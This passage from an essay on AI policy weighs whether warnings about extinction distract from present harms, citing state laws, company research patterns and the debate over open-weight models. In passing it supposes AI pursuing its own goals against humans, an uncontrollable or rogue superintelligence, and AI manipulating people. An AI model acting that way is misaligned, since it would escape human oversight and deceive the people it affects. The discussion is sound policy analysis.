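The paper's criticism of the causal claims is convincing. Its positive evidence is less convincing, because it consists mostly of examples showing that people still pay attention to present harms. Attention to those harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he isn't neutral.

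### Laws

Recent American laws so far give little support to the distraction argument. They are evidence of what legislators do with their time, which surveys of the public can't measure.

For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state committees on AI that had published one. Discrimination was mentioned in 61% of the reports, and inequality or worse jobs in 44%. None mentioned that AI might pursue its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the research literature used for comparison did. Only about three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so committees writing today might give more space to these dangers.

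Legislatures have also addressed everyday harms this year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots. California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone, a ban no other state has. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) also describes bills on health care, advertising and independent audits.

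According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California, at least, has therefore passed both kinds of law. Nobody can say how many more laws on bias or surveillance it would have passed if its legislators had never heard of superintelligence, but there is little sign that they neglected those issues.

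News coverage has a similar balance. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified the AI harms that news media reported, and existential risks made up about 3.5% of them.

### Research and companies' incentives

The evidence for the distraction argument is stronger for research inside AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most of the work on ethics and bias to universities. Only 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Neither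 group had a paper on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, even though families were already suing one chatbot company over self-harm among teenagers.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology but don't test how much each contributed. The commercial incentives alone could explain most of the pattern. Alignment research makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers will pay for, so a company would do a lot of it even if nobody feared extinction. A company also has a commercial reason not to publish evidence that its product is addictive.

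The number of papers on a subject is only a rough guide to its funding, since one experiment on a large model can cost more than a hundred surveys. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, which suggests that funders haven't abandoned the subject. That funding doesn't show whether those organisations would have received more if existential risk had attracted less, so the distraction argument remains mostly untested for research funding.

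Companies might still benefit from warning that AI could kill everyone, as the *Nature* editors and El Louadi suspect. Such warnings are a risky way to avoid regulation, though, and three states have responded by regulating the companies that build the most powerful models. But those laws are fairly light. California's reporting threshold, for example, was too high to cover even the Hugging Face breach. A company might accept rules like that if they made stricter privacy or competition laws seem less urgent, but this would be hard to prove without seeing what its lobbyists ask for in private.

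### The opposite complaint

Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true." They give little reason for this, and their own argument seems to count against it, because if a legislature can pass only so many laws, a law on chatbots also takes time it could have spent on superintelligence.

Everyday harms will probably get more attention than superintelligence because their victims can sue, vote and talk to journalists. Superintelligence hasn't harmed anyone yet, and if it ever harms billions of people, it will be too late for them to lobby. The state committees never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, as we would expect if concern about everyday harms took attention from superintelligence. This doesn't prove that attention to bias crowded the subject out, since committee members may have found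 it implausible or thought it was the federal government's job.

Campaigners may make the imbalance worse if they choose the most effective message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. Public concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The researchers tested such messages on 1,063 people.

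This advice could be useful to someone who wants stronger regulation of any kind. But voters who are angry about teenage loneliness will probably get laws that address it, and even excellent laws on that subject could do almost nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence it can't control.

### Price's case for dealing with both

Price criticises the *Nature* editorial with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

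Price suggests that an AI that could kill everyone should meet a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The forecasters' median estimates for this century are all far above that rate. Even the 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is 38,000 times as high.

Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. Such an argument can make any absurd threat seem urgent. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is a good answer if those experts are reliable. But his rule only determines which dangers deserve serious consideration. How much attention each should get also depends on what the attention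 would achieve.

Price thinks people should deal with short-term and long-term risks together, because good regulation has to cover both and decisions made now can limit what is possible later. For example, a government that hires skilled inspectors to check today's medical and hiring software could later send them to inspect a superintelligence laboratory. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to cooperate, since separate groups of specialists would waste some of both.

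Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues partly agree, but they expect too much from this approach. They suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This would help against ordinary criminals but would be a poor defence against a system more persuasive than any human.

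### Where the two aims agree and conflict

Keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command, as Shulman and Thornley recommend, would reduce both dangers. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree on this, although they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. Governments can adopt the ban without deciding whether flawed present-day systems or a hostile superintelligence is the bigger danger.

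The two aims conflict over open-weight models. Nobody can take these models back after their release, so someone who fears losing control of AI has a strong reason to restrict the release of very capable ones. But Richards and colleagues warn that such restrictions could make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. Outside researchers can study an open model for bias without asking the company's permission, and a small firm can build on it without paying a large one.

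Open models could also help a terrorist make a virus well before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the conflict isn't simply between present and future concerns. Governments could reduce this conflict by restricting only the most dangerous models and requiring their developers to let independent researchers examine them. Strauss and colleagues propose similar access to records of how people use AI products, with limited samples for academics and deeper access for accredited auditors who agree to keep the records confidential. Such access would restore much of the transparency lost by restricting models, but small firms would still depend on the companies that own the best ones.
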